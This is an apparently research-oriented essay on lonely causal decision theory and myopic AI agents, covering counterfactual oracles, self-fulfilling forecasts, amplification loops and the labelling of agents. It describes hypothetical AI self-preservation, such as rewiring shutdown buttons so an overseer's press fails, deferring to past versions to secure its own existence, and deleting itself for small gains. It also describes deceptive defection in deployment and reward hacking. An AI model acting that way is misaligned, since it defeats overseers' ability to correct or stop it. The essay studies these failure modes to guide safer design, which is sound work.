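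This result needs a prior that allows some chance of the agent cooperating, despite what the post says about priors. The agent prefers to defect only because it might be in deployment. If it were certain that it always defects, it would conclude that it never gets past the first training step, so it would have no preference.

### Lonely but not short-sighted

LCDT has no time limit. An agent can pursue consequences decades away as long as it can bring them about without influencing anybody's decision. It can also make use of its own future decisions without trying to influence them. Suppose starting a paperclip factory costs 1 now, and the factory pays 10 if the agent later decides to finish it. The agent thinks it can't affect that later decision, but it has a prior probability for it. Starting the factory is worthwhile if that probability is above 10%.

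Shimi and Hubinger say this requires a very specific prior, one that strongly expects the agent to carry on. But a weak expectation is enough when the payoff is large, as in this example. Another reader suggested a prior on which the agent does nothing after its present action. That would block such plans, but the reader worried that it would also stop the agent from thinking a problem through in several steps.

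One critic found the word "myopia" misleading for an agent that still plans for the future, and Shimi offered "selective myopia" and "agent myopia" instead. LCDT is closest to consequence-blindness among the restrictions compared earlier. It removes the reason to report 1.0 on the charity appeal or to hold evidence back for a later turn. But an LCDT agent might still answer Monday's question badly to make Tuesday's easier, if the answer affects Tuesday's outcome through machinery rather than through people.

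### Why the variants fail

Shimi and Hubinger had planned to present many myopic decision theories side by side, but every alternative they tried turned out weaker than LCDT.

LCDT[*N*] lets influence pass through *N* other decisions before cutting it. LCDT[0] is ordinary LCDT, and as *N* grows the rule approaches CDT. Even *N* = 1 allows too much influence. In the charity appeal, the donors' decision is the first on the path, so an LCDT[1] agent leaves their arrow in place and reports 1.0. In the repeated imitation task, it fails the early rounds on purpose because each has a direct arrow to the human's final choice. It also tampers with the simulated HCH and doesn't always defect in the deception problem.

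Symmetric CDT goes further than LCDT by also cutting the arrows between all the other agents. This makes it bad at predicting groups. Suppose an appeal succeeds only if a large donor and a crowd of small donors both give. The large donor gives with probability 0.5, and the small donors give exactly when the large one does. LCDT predicts a 0.5 chance of success. Symmetric CDT treats the two decisions as independent, so it predicts 0.25. The same mistake makes it predict HCH badly, because HCH consists entirely of people relying on one another's answers.

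Nash LCDT makes the usual cuts and then assumes that the other agents will do whatever is worst for it. A person who wanted to make imitation as hard as possible would choose at random, so the agent has no reason to prefer one answer to another. Suppose the charity's donors can produce any chance from 0.3 to 0.8. The predictor's safest report is then 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25 whatever the donors do. It would report 0.5 for every appeal whose donors could make the chance 0.5, so its forecasts would be useless.

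Like Nash LCDT, Nash CDT assumes that other agents will thwart it, but it doesn't cut the causal links from its decision to those agents. It therefore expects them to see its choice before they act. If it were imitating someone who moved second, it would expect never to match them. Shimi and Hubinger think it has all of Nash LCDT's problems and perhaps more.

### What the cut does to incentives

The post describes the cut informally, but causal influence diagrams can describe it exactly. Researchers developed these diagrams to analyze which variables an agent has reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) divides the nodes of a causal diagram into decisions, utilities and everything else. Roughly, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over *X* if changing how its decision affects *X* would change its utility, even with all the decision's other effects held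 fixed. The paper proves that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to a utility.

In the charity example, we can treat the donors as an ordinary node with known habits. Before the cut, a path runs from the report through the donors to the score, so the predictor can have an incentive to control them. The cut removes this path, so by the theorem the predictor has no such incentive, whatever the numbers are. The theorem doesn't rule out side effects. A lonely predictor that publishes 0.55 still raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.575, although it doesn't choose the report for that purpose.

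*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the same idea into a training objective, generalizing a 2016 proposal by Taylor. The designers mark some part of the world as delicate, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then maximizes its reward as if the delicate part developed as it would under a default action. LCDT's prior plays the role of that default. If the charity's designers mark the donors as delicate and choose "publish nothing" as the default, the predictor reports 0.5, the counterfactual oracle's answer. If the default is to publish 0.5, the predictor reports 0.55.

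In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. Taking the long path gives a reward of 1, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path gives 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while one trained on the new objective takes the long path. When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. An LCDT agent should likewise make use of whatever people have decided without trying to change their decisions.

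Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment shows the limits of removing an incentive. They simulated a population of recommendation systems whose users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Ordinary training rewarded the systems for making tastes more predictable. When the researchers marked users' preferences as delicate, tastes drifted more slowly and accuracy barely fell. But tastes still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers conclude that the method is safe only where unintended influence does little harm. The same condition applies to LCDT, which also leaves side effects in place.

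The recommender example also shows how indiscriminate LCDT's rule is. Farquhar and colleagues did not mark loyalty as protected, so their systems could still win users over with good recommendations. LCDT protects every decision by every agent, so it would remove the incentive to give people a reason to come back as well as the incentive to shape their tastes.

Training on such an objective is difficult in practice because, except for effects within a single time step, no experiment can measure how much of an action's effect travels along the chosen paths alone. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions. In the charity example, no one can run a real appeal in which the predictor publishes 0.8 and the donors respond as if it had published something typical.

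### Planning in an edited world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* separates the world an agent learns about from the world it plans in. The agent learns an accurate model, the designers' program edits a copy of it, and the agent then takes the action in the real world that works best in the edited copy. Holtman argued that LCDT fits this description, where the edit is cutting the arrows.

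His own designs make different edits. One gives the agent a stop button that has no effect in its planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to keep anyone from pressing it. It may still have an indirect reason: an agent that wants paperclips might plan to threaten people into making them, and the threat would work better if the agent first blocked access to the button. LCDT removes this motive, because the threat works by changing people's decisions, which an LCDT agent assumes it can't influence. But LCDT doesn't stop the agent from disconnecting the button's wire, because the wire isn't an agent.

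Holtman also compared LCDT with counterfactual oracles by where each breaks the chain of influence. For the charity, the chain runs from the predictor's answer to the published page, then to the donors' decisions, then to the result. A counterfactual oracle breaks the first link, so donors in its imagined world see a blank page, and it reports 0.5. LCDT breaks the last link before a human decision, so in its imagined world the page shows the real report but the donors act as if they had read a typical one, and the predictor reports 0.3 + 0.5*m*.

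Cutting the first link doesn't require deciding what counts as an agent. The unlabelled matching fund would also receive a blank page, so it couldn't reintroduce the distortion. But people who receive a blank page may look for another forecast, whereas the donors in a lonely predictor's model have already received one.

Other oracles still affect what a lonely predictor reports. Suppose two organizations each use a lonely predictor with a prior mean of 0.5, and donors respond to the average of the two reports. Each predictor treats its own influence as settled but has to predict the other's report. Both report about 0.567, which is between the 0.55 that one would report alone and the fixed point of 0.6.

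Holtman suggested cutting the diagram in another place, just after the human decision. The designers would remove the arrows that leave the donors' node and add a new node that predicts donations from earlier information, such as last year's results. He finds this easier to draw than averaging over a prior. He regards LCDT as a useful but imperfect way to suppress manipulation, comparable to short time limits and steep discounting. His own edits change only the software that the agent imagines itself running. He thinks they produce a more plausible world than LCDT's, where people can keep acting as if something that has plainly happened had not.

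## Is lonely causal decision theory coherent?

A donor could read a forecast of 0.9 and respond as if it were 0.5, though that would be odd. Joe Collman, who also raised the self-deletion case, argued in the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that a lonely agent usually has to imagine people doing things they can't do, which is worse than imagining odd behavior.

### The burnt kite

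Adam is flying a kite. An LCDT agent can remark on the weather or burn the kite. Adam can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, but if the kite burns he can only gesticulate. Suppose the agent's prior gives burning a probability of 10%, and Adam picks at random among the options he has. LCDT averages over this prior, so the agent predicts that Adam has all three options with probability 0.9 and moves the kite with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The agent must keep that probability fixed when it considers burning the kite, so it still expects Adam to move the kite with 60% probability after it has burned.

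Collman's argument generalizes from this case:

1. While choosing, a lonely agent holds fixed both the options other people will have and how they will choose among them.
2. Almost any act that has an effect changes somebody's later options, if only slightly.
3. People's options depend on facts about the world. Adam can't move a kite that doesn't exist.
4. So the agent must believe either that its acts do nothing or that people will do what its acts have made impossible.

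If an agent's acts have no effects, it has no reason to prefer one act to another. Otherwise it might be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that Adam is flying it.

Shimi confirmed the first premise, and the second is hard to deny. The argument's strength comes mostly from the third. Collman did not object to an agent that is wrong about how other people think, since people could in principle think the way the agent believes they do, but Adam could not fly a burnt kite whatever his psychology.

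### What the replies deny

Hubinger accepted the conclusion and asked what harm it would do. He argued that the agent uses the impossible model only when it makes a decision, and learns from an accurate one. He was rejecting an unstated fifth step, that an agent with an impossible model will choose badly, and did not dispute the other four.

Shimi denied the third premise, at least inside the cut diagram. Once the arrows are removed and Adam's node has its new probabilities, the diagram no longer represents the fact that moving a kite requires a kite, so the agent's calculation can't contain a contradiction. This is correct as mathematics, but it doesn't address Collman's objection. Collman later explained that by "incoherent" he meant a model that matches no set of possible worlds. He asked for an example in which a lonely agent changes a person's options and still draws sensible conclusions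 about the combined result. Shimi replied that there is no such example, and that imitation tasks don't need one.

Holtman objected to the fourth step by adding another possibility. He pointed out that a causal model always computes a score for every act, though the score may be strange. In this possibility, Adam mimes after the fire, making the right gestures and perhaps holding a rope with nothing on the end of it. Holtman treats coherence as a matter of degree. He worries that, in practice, the cut may give the learned parts of a model inputs unlike anything in their training, and that those parts may return garbage.

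I think Holtman is right about the contradiction, and a piece of modelling advice explains why.

 

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) recommends that the variables in a causal diagram be logically independent, so that no value of one variable rules out a value of another by definition. "The kite is ash" and "Adam moves the kite left" break this rule, and that poor choice of variables produced the contradiction. If the diagram instead describes Adam's options as hand movements, and the kite's position depends on both his hands and the state of the kite, the agent can consistently imagine him pulling left on nothing.

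Steven Byrnes, another reader, raised a different worry, that an agent clever enough to build a causal model would notice that an arrow belongs wherever LCDT has cut one. Hubinger answered that the agent does know about those arrows but doesn't count them when it decides. That makes LCDT sound more like a preference than a belief. The agent wants a good score, but gives no weight to any part of it that it would gain by influencing other agents. Like the oracle with a counterfactual objective, it needn't believe anything false. But its preferences are still strange, because it has to put a value on Adam flying a burnt kite.

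The objection has little force against a pure forecaster, but much more against an agent that builds, moves or burns things. The charity's predictor only chooses a number, and donors can give or refuse to give whichever number it chooses. A new report gives donors some new options, such as quoting it, but the predictor's score doesn't depend on those.

### The same facts in two diagrams

Collman noticed that the agent's conclusions can depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. One modeller might write that the kite exists if Adam is able to fly it, and another that it exists if nobody has burned it. In the real world the two statements agree. After the cut, an agent that burns the kite concludes from the first statement that the kite survives and from the second that it doesn't.

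The charity can run into the same problem if it also lets an LCDT predictor run its payment page, because the predictor could take the page down. No money would then arrive, and a forecast of 0 would be perfect. Suppose that, under the prior, the mean report is 0.5 and the page is expected to stay up, so the predictor puts the chance of success at 0.55.

| How the diagram is drawn | Expected loss with page up | Expected loss with page down | What the predictor does |
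|---|---|---|---|
| The page affects whether donors give, and their gifts determine the result | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | Leaves the page up and reports 0.55 |
| Donors decide whether to try to give, and the result depends on their attempts and on the page | 0.2475 | 0 | Takes the page down and reports 0 |

If the page affects the result only through the donors, LCDT cuts that path. The predictor then expects gifts to arrive even if it removes the page, so it gains nothing by removing it. If the diagram also has an arrow directly from the page to the result, the predictor ruins the appeal to get a perfect score, as a CDT predictor would with either diagram. Unfortunately, the advice about logical independence favors the diagram with the direct arrow, because nobody can give through a page that doesn't exist.

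Collman suggested a repair in the opposite direction. The modeller adds a node for everyone's future options directly after the agent's act, sends as much of the act's influence as possible through that node, and treats the node as part of an agent. This removes the contradiction, but the acting agent now predicts that setting fire to the kite won't burn it. Collman worried that such an agent would think its acts had almost no effect.

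### Deciding what counts as an agent

LCDT's guarantee also depends on which nodes in the diagram are labeled as agents. One commenter imagined an agent reasoning that it can't influence any person, but that it has found inputs to certain biological neural networks that produce the results it wants. Shimi and Hubinger hoped a good world model would contain the concept of an agent. Large language models might have this concept, since so much of the text they learn from uses it. Holtman pointed out that a single node in a learned model may combine people with vases and conveyor belts, though he thought even imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation.

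Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on icy ground usually runs right, where the cheese is 90% of the time. If experimenters move the cheese to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts running left. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't change when the pipe gets wider. People reliably adapt to such changes, partly because someone can tell them what has changed.

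The matching fund from the earlier charity example is a harder case. The fund follows a fixed formula and won't respond if its money starts going to another cause, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have written a different formula in that case, so the fund and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats the same way. Whether we count the designers along with the fund determines whether the predictor with a prior mean of 0.6 reports 0.65 or 0.60.

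They say the same of AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the learned policy generally can't adapt, so only the policy and its training process together count as an agent. A model with fixed weights might therefore fail to label its own later choices as decisions, and LCDT would then let it plan to influence them. A model that changes its behavior when told about new circumstances would still count as an agent on its own.

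Kenton and colleagues prove that, under demanding assumptions, their procedure recovers the correct labels from experiments. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and experimenters must be able to alter how each variable depends on the others. The procedure can also miss an agent whose choices affect its own payoff only by influencing another agent's policy. A donor who gives to set an example is in roughly this position.

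If a diagram fails to label an agent, the analysis can miss an incentive. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic" that estimates their reward. If the diagram labels the critic as an agent but not the actor, the standard analysis finds no incentive to influence the surroundings or the reward, even though the system as a whole is trying to influence both.

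Later work casts doubt on whether there is one correct set of labels. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, show that the procedure finds an agent in one causal diagram of a mouse but not in another that represents essentially the same model. The diagrams differ only in whether the modeller has marked some variables as "mechanisms", the rules by which other variables behave. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the problem is general, because calling something an agent requires choosing its boundary, the variables that describe it, and what counts as a real goal or as adapting. They leave open how to make these choices. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects this view because it makes agency a matter of perspective. It proposes instead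 that only systems with the highest of three classes of information processing can be agents. Such a necessary condition could identify which arrows LCDT can safely leave alone, but not which ones it must cut.

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with a score that measures how much better one can predict a choice by assuming it serves some goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so four times in five scores 0.19, and one that runs at random scores 0. To use this score, LCDT would need a cutoff, and any cutoff could exclude people who are nearly undecided. For example, a donor who gives 55% of the time whatever happens scores about 0.005, but undecided donors may be the easiest to sway. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a low score may only mean that someone measured the wrong variables.

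One could label doubtful cases as agents. Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching an LCDT agent to copy people's habit of seeing agents everywhere. This would do the charity's predictor little harm. If it also treated the payment page as an agent, it would leave the page up and report 0.55 under either diagram, because its report affects its score directly. But an agent that has to work through machines and other objects could no longer plan to use any that were labeled as agents.

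### Rewiring the buttons

Even with perfect labels, an agent can change what a person's choice does without influencing the choice itself. Collman's example has two buttons. Suppose button A shuts the agent down, button B lets it continue, and the agent expects its overseer to press A with probability 0.9. If continuing is worth 1 and shutdown is worth 0, the agent's expected value is 0.1. It can raise this to 0.9 by swapping the buttons' wires. LCDT doesn't prevent the swap, because it cuts the arrow from the agent to the overseer but not the arrow from the agent to the wiring.

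Shimi called this "myopic defection" rather than deception. The agent doesn't think it can affect what the overseer does, so it wouldn't bother to hide the rewiring, and developers could catch it in training. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide the rewiring, but saw no reason for it to reveal anything either. He also pointed out that if developers train away every trick they notice, only the tricks they don't notice will remain, even if the agent never intends to conceal anything.

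An outside agent can also regain influence over an LCDT agent through a mechanism that isn't itself an agent. Another reader of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* imagined a hostile agent that simulates 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and uses a very simple program to reward each copy for a particular act. The LCDT agent may conclude that it is probably one of the copies. Because the program isn't an agent, LCDT keeps the causal link between the act and the reward.

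### Small gains and ignored harms

Suppose an act gains ε through a causal path that contains no agents and loses *L* through paths that contain agents. CDT weighs ε against *L*. LCDT counts only ε, so it recommends the act however large *L* is. In the self-deletion case, if free disk space is worth 1 and the agent's future work is worth 1,000, an LCDT agent calculates that deleting itself gains 1.

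This verdict also depends on the diagram. If an arrow runs directly from deletion to disk space, deletion looks worthwhile. If disk space instead depends on the future self's memory use, and that memory use is drawn as part of the future self, the agent expects deletion to free nothing.

Collman accepted that such an agent wouldn't deceive its developers in training, but he couldn't see how they would find a lonely agent that behaved well. With almost any goal in almost any environment, the agent could gain a little by making other people worse off. Hubinger replied that developers should give it a task with no such opportunities. If it only has to imitate HCH, all it can improve without going through an agent is the match between its answer and HCH's, and deleting itself doesn't improve that match. The charity's predictor is equally safe while it controls only its report, but it stopped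 being safe when it also controlled the payment page.

### What the agent expects of itself

How far ahead a lonely agent can plan depends on its prior. Suppose the paperclip factory costs 1 to start, pays 10, and needs several later steps. Suppose also that the prior gives each step the same independent chance of happening. If that chance is 0.5, the project is worth starting when it needs at most three later steps. The limit rises to 21 steps at 0.9 and 229 at 0.99. An agent that reliably finishes what it starts, and knows this about itself, can therefore plan a long way ahead. Designers could prevent this only by giving it false beliefs about its own habits.

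This is a new form of the kite problem. The later self can't finish a factory that nobody has started, so its options depend on the present choice. Suppose it would finish a started factory half of the time. If the prior probability of starting is *s*, LCDT's averaging step fixes the chance of finishing at 0.5*s*, whatever the agent does now. Starting is then worthwhile only if *s* is above 0.2. Whether the agent starts a factory therefore depends on how strongly it already expected to, even though the factory is equally profitable either way.

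Holtman gave an example in which the prior changes how an agent treats an opponent. A football-playing agent is stronger when it kicks to the left, and a goalkeeper has learned its habits over many games. Suppose a kick scores 90% of the time if the goalkeeper goes the wrong way, 50% if the ball and the goalkeeper both go left, and 30% if they both go right. With a prior based on its habits, the agent might expect the goalkeeper to go left 80% of the time. Kicking right then scores 78% of the time and kicking left 58%, so it kicks right. With a random prior, which treats both kicks as equally likely, it might expect the goalkeeper to go each way half the time. Kicking left then scores 70% and kicking right 60%, so it kicks left. Holtman regarded exploiting the goalkeeper's expectations as a form of deception and preferred the random prior. Shimi disagreed, because the kick openly reveals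 what the agent wants.

### Would a lonely agent keep its rule?

Hubinger argued that even a clever LCDT agent would never get rid of LCDT's restriction, although the restriction reduces its reward, because the agent would have to use LCDT to decide whether to modify itself, and LCDT gives it no motive to do so.

The lonely agent has no motive to keep its decision rule either. Suppose a new version of its program takes up slightly less memory and happens to use ordinary CDT. If the saved memory benefits the agent through a causal path that contains no agents, it will install the new version, because it gives no weight to the change in its later decisions. Shimi and Hubinger's assumption that an indifferent agent leaves itself alone helps only when the change brings no side benefit.

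A larger gap is that LCDT does not specify how to build the diagram it uses. It takes the labels, options and probabilities as given, and the arguments that it is myopic cover only what it does with the diagram, not the process that builds it.

The agent can't easily use LCDT to do this learning itself. Learning is useful because it improves later decisions, which a lonely agent thinks it can't affect. It wouldn't give up 0.001 of today's score to study last year's appeals, even if doing so would improve every later forecast by 0.01. So the learning has to come from a separate process, such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss. Hubinger's reply to the kite objection relies on this separate process to keep the underlying model accurate, but LCDT doesn't restrict that process.

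If training scores published forecasts, it will favor a diagram in which the donors have no labels. With labels and a prior mean of 0.5, the charity's predictor reports 0.55 and has an expected loss of 0.245. Without labels, it reports 1.0 and has an expected loss of 0.20. Training could therefore remove the protection without changing the decision rule. Testing whether the diagram predicts donors' reactions wouldn't reveal this, since a diagram can predict people very well without labelling them as agents. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that overseers could one day inspect both the rule and the labelled diagram, provided there was a clean way to label agents.

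## Models that predict their own answers and those of their copies

An LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence its own later decisions, just as it assumes that it can't influence other agents' decisions. This matters most in amplification and distillation, where the model has to predict the answer an overseer will give after consulting a version of the model.

Suppose the overseer must decide whether the charity should launch another appeal. She asks a helper for the probability that the right answer is yes. The helper reports *h*, and she then says yes with probability 0.3 + 0.5*h*. The model in training reports a probability *p* that she will say yes.

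If the helper is a frozen earlier version that answers 0.5, the overseer says yes with probability 0.55 whatever the new model reports. The expected squared error is (*p* − 0.55)² + 0.2475, and the honest report, 0.55, minimizes it. If the helper is the model now in training, *h* equals *p* and the expected loss is 0.30 − 0.1*p*, as it was with the donors, so the best report is again 1.0.

Freezing the helper breaks the loop only within a round, because today's model becomes the helper in the next one. If the model cares only about the current round, successive versions report 0.55, 0.575 and so on toward 0.6. A model that also cared about the next round's loss would already report 0.60 in the first round, giving up 0.0025 now to save about 0.0044 later. (It is a coincidence that this equals the fixed point.)

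### Where the training target comes from

The published implementation of iterated amplification falls between these two cases. Christiano and colleagues save the overseer's time by training a second model to imitate her. The main model learns from answers that this imitator composes with help from copies of the main model. The imitator has to keep learning throughout training, because the copies' subanswers change as the main model does.

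The copies that supply those subanswers use a running average of the model's weights over a horizon of 1,000 training batches. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the target network in Q-learning, a slowly changing copy that supplies the values a reinforcement learner trains toward. Early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it barely slowed learning. If answers change in proportion to weights, a jump of 0.1 in the model's report shifts the helper's answer by about 0.0001 in the next batch and the overseer's chance of saying yes by about 0.00005.

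By the time the model trains on an answer, the answer is stored text. Gradient descent treats it as a constant, which in practice has the effect of a stop-gradient, so the search moves toward 0.6 instead of 1.0.

Designers who use reinforcement learning have to choose which outputs each reward reinforces. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize passages of a novel, then to summarize those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. To judge the higher-level summaries, human labelers relied on lower-level ones written by an existing model. A passage summary could make the next level's task easier or harder, but each summary was treated as a separate episode, and no reward passed between levels. Training therefore never rewarded the model for writing a bland passage summary to make the higher-level task easier.

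The inputs still shifted. Wu and colleagues note that each model trained on summaries by a different model, so its own summaries differed from those it had trained on, especially near the top of the tree. In their experience, further training on the lowest level also improved the summaries one level up.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) goes further in sharing weights. An agent splits a task among child instances of the same policy and writes the criteria for judging each child's work. Because the same weights produce both the criteria and the work, training would reward easy criteria without an outside check. The method therefore trains the criteria to agree with verified outcomes.

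Recent work on self-distillation shows that such loops are sensitive to how often the helper is updated. In self-distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher, which is a version of the same model with extra information, such as feedback on the student's attempt. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) varied how often the teacher copied the student's weights while an 8-billion-parameter model learned to answer chemistry questions. When the teacher updated at every step, the model's answers grew to nearly 17,000 tokens within 14 steps and the run had to stop. A teacher that updated every 50 steps gave the best score after 100 steps, 0.755, compared with 0.697 for one that never updated. But in a 300-step run, that schedule collapsed at step 189 and ended with a score of zero, because the teacher had copied a fault from the student and then kept training the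 student to reproduce it. Updating only after the student's reward had improved and its answer lengths looked stable gave a score of 0.806.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) likewise found that a frozen teacher was stable but weaker, that using the current student as its own teacher made training diverge, and that a moving average worked best. The models in these collapses weren't steering their targets. Guo and colleagues' loss has an explicit stop-gradient on the teacher, so training doesn't reward the student for how its changes affect later targets. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, concludes that the stop-gradient remains necessary at every step and that freezing the teacher's weights is what limits performance. A stop-gradient therefore removes the incentive to steer the target but doesn't guarantee that training will be stable.

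A model can also learn to predict itself directly. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to a language model and trains it to answer questions about what the same model does as an assistant. For some questions, the observer reports a probability and receives a Brier score. The assistant never sees the observer's answers, so it cannot react to them. However, the two roles share weights, so training the observer can still change the assistant it describes. The labels come from the original assistant and would become outdated if its behavior changed, so this training alternates with steps that pull the assistant back toward its original behavior.

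The observer detected misbehavior such as lying and reward hacking better than outside monitors did. Given one transcript with the behavior and one without, it ranked them correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 83% for a more capable outside model reading the transcripts. Two larger models that trained on the observer's data but didn't share the assistant's weights scored 68% and 65%. Training the observer also made the assistant easier for other methods to monitor. This looks like a welcome side effect rather than steering, because the labels described the original assistant, so the observer got no reward for making the current one more predictable.

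### A copy that models a copy

Rubi and Johannes explain why building a predictor that doesn't represent itself as part of the world it predicts may not prevent loops. Such a predictor can have an accurate model of the machine it runs on without identifying that machine as itself. To forecast the charity appeal, it has to work out what the machine will publish. The machine is doing the same thing, so the predictor models a copy that models a copy, and it may end up at a fixed point without searching for one.

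John_Maxwell, who had earlier argued that a predictor wouldn't single itself out by default, worked through the details in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). If each simulated copy has slightly less computing power than the one simulating it, a copy near the bottom eventually crashes and publishes nothing. The copy above it predicts the result of an appeal with no published forecast, and outputs 0.5. The next copy up predicts the result of an appeal where the charity publishes 0.5, and outputs 0.55. Each layer moves the forecast one step closer to 0.6, much as each added reserve oracle did when people could ask again after an erasure.

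A predictor can arrive at a self-fulfilling prophecy without nested simulation if it believes that some machine's forecasts always come true. Suppose it builds its own forecast by revising a story about the future until the story is plausible. It will reject any version in which the trusted machine is wrong, so the story it settles on will contain a self-fulfilling prophecy. Maxwell granted that the revisions might not always converge, but fixed points are among the most plausible stories, so a good search will tend to find one. If the trusted machine is a different system, the predictor's ignorance of itself doesn't prevent this.

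The regress ends if the bottom layer answers without modelling any predictor. That layer could be the simpler predictor that Rubi and Johannes proposed as a stand-in, or a fixed prior over the predictor's own answers. In amplification, a frozen helper serves as the bottom layer, and each round of distillation adds one layer above it. The final answer is then definite, but it depends on the bottom layer's output.

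### An LCDT agent that imitates HCH

Shimi and Hubinger most wanted a lonely agent for the task of predicting HCH, the idealized tree of people consulting one another. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, the agent has no motive to alter HCH, because it could do so only through a simulated person's decision, so it can only try to predict HCH well. Hubinger argued that the agent could safely put great effort into this, choosing between methods of simulation and dividing computing time among them.

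Predicting people who plan ahead doesn't give the agent their goals, but if the people in the tree are deceptive, a faithful imitation will be deceptive too. Holtman worried that small errors in a model of one person would compound into large ones over many consultations. Collman thought this manageable if the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate, because its uncertainty would then grow with each consultation instead of leaving it with confident mistakes.

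The main difficulty Collman raises is that an efficient simulation of people will probably contain parts that count as agents, and LCDT misjudges any change that works through them. Suppose a correct imitation needs both a lookup table and a simulated person to get their parts right, and each does so 90% of the time. The imitation then matches HCH 81% of the time. Shortening the notes that both use would raise the table's accuracy to 95% but lower the person's to 60%, for a true match rate of 57%. If the agent's prior assigns a high probability to the notes staying as they are, LCDT holds the person's accuracy at 90% and calculates a match rate of 85.5%. So the agent shortens the notes and makes its imitation worse. For the same reason, it would refuse to spend even a moment on longer notes that helped only the person.

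Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern, but replied that it arises only if the agent runs other agents internally. He said LCDT would push the agent to imitate HCH by other means, which might be safer but might also be impossible to do efficiently. Collman doubted that the distinction would hold, because a simulation that gives the same response as a person to every input is, by any behavioral test, as much an agent as the person is. Describing the simulation as a collection of parts that aren't agents doesn't solve the problem, because the same description would remove LCDT's protection from real people.

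He also pointed out that an agent may create other agents by accident, since LCDT gives it no reason either to create them or to avoid creating them. Hubinger said the underlying problem is how an agent divides its own thinking into separate computations and decides which to label, and noted that every theory based on CDT faces this problem. Neither had a solution. Collman suggested a hierarchy in which each lonely agent may influence only lonely agents of a higher rank, but said it probably wouldn't work.

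### Choices as evidence about copies

Xu and Hubinger's button example showed that an agent that cares only about its current score may still act to benefit other episodes if it treats its choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose. This can happen even if the copies don't always agree. Suppose that each week a model can add 0.01 to its own expected loss to lower next week's by 0.05. If it treats its choice as evidence, it expects a lower loss this week from making the trade whenever the previous copy is more than 20 percentage points more likely to have made it if the model does than if it doesn't.

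Rubi and Johannes conclude that an acausal decision theory, which counts such correlations as influence, can cancel the benefits of myopia. They think this is especially likely when the oracle expects to be asked more questions before the first one resolves.

Causal reasoning blocks that argument, but it doesn't help a model that is unsure which instance it is. Xu and Hubinger illustrate this with two self-interested players, Alice and Bob, in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The rules swap their moves half of the time, so that each player gets the payoff for having made the other's choice.

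| Alice chooses | Bob chooses | Alice's payoff without swaps | Alice's average payoff with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −1 | −1 |

Alice never does worse by defecting when there are no swaps, but an even chance of a swap makes cooperating better for her whatever Bob does, although she still cares only about herself. Any chance *s* above one third is enough, because defecting against a cooperator has an expected payoff of 2 − 3*s*.

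The same uncertainty could bring back the bland subanswers in amplification. Suppose a bland answer worsens the helper's score by 0.05 and improves the score of the copy predicting the overseer by 0.15. A helper that knows it will receive its own score gives a useful answer. If it thinks it has more than a 25% chance of receiving the other copy's score, it gives the bland one.

Xu and Hubinger's other case is a version of counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which an agent accepts a real loss because of what its willingness to do so would bring about in a different situation. An agent has a STOP button, which gives it 1 and ends everything, and a DEFERENCE button, which takes 1 from it and gives the previous episode's agent 10. STOP looks better if the agent takes its own existence as given. But the agent may be a simulation that its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist,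 in which case choosing DEFERENCE improves its chances of existing.

Deferring leaves the agent with −1 and never existing presumably leaves it with 0, so the rewards alone don't justify deferring. The argument works only if the agent values its own existence at more than 1. Xu and Hubinger worry that a trained model might defer to the values of earlier versions because it suspects that they would otherwise have prevented its existence. This doesn't require a simulation, because the model's past self might just reason about what the model would do.

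Caspar Oesterheld proposed the hostile simulator described earlier, which runs 1,000 copies of an LCDT agent and rewards them for a chosen act. Suppose the charity's predictor would honestly report 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25, and the simulator gives a perfect score to copies that report 1.0. If the predictor is the real one and treats the donors' response as fixed, reporting 1.0 raises its expected loss to 0.50. So it should report 1.0 only if it thinks it is more likely than not to be a copy.

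Suppose the predictor puts the chance that any such simulator exists at 1%. If it weights each possible world by the number of instances of itself that world contains, it concludes that it is a copy with probability 91% and reports 1.0. If it instead leaves the probability of the simulator's world at 1%, it reports its honest forecast. The forecast therefore depends on a philosophical dispute about how to reason about one's place in the world, which has nothing to do with the appeal. Oesterheld added that such a simulator could also undo LCDT's result in the deception problem, where an LCDT agent always defects early enough for developers to catch it.

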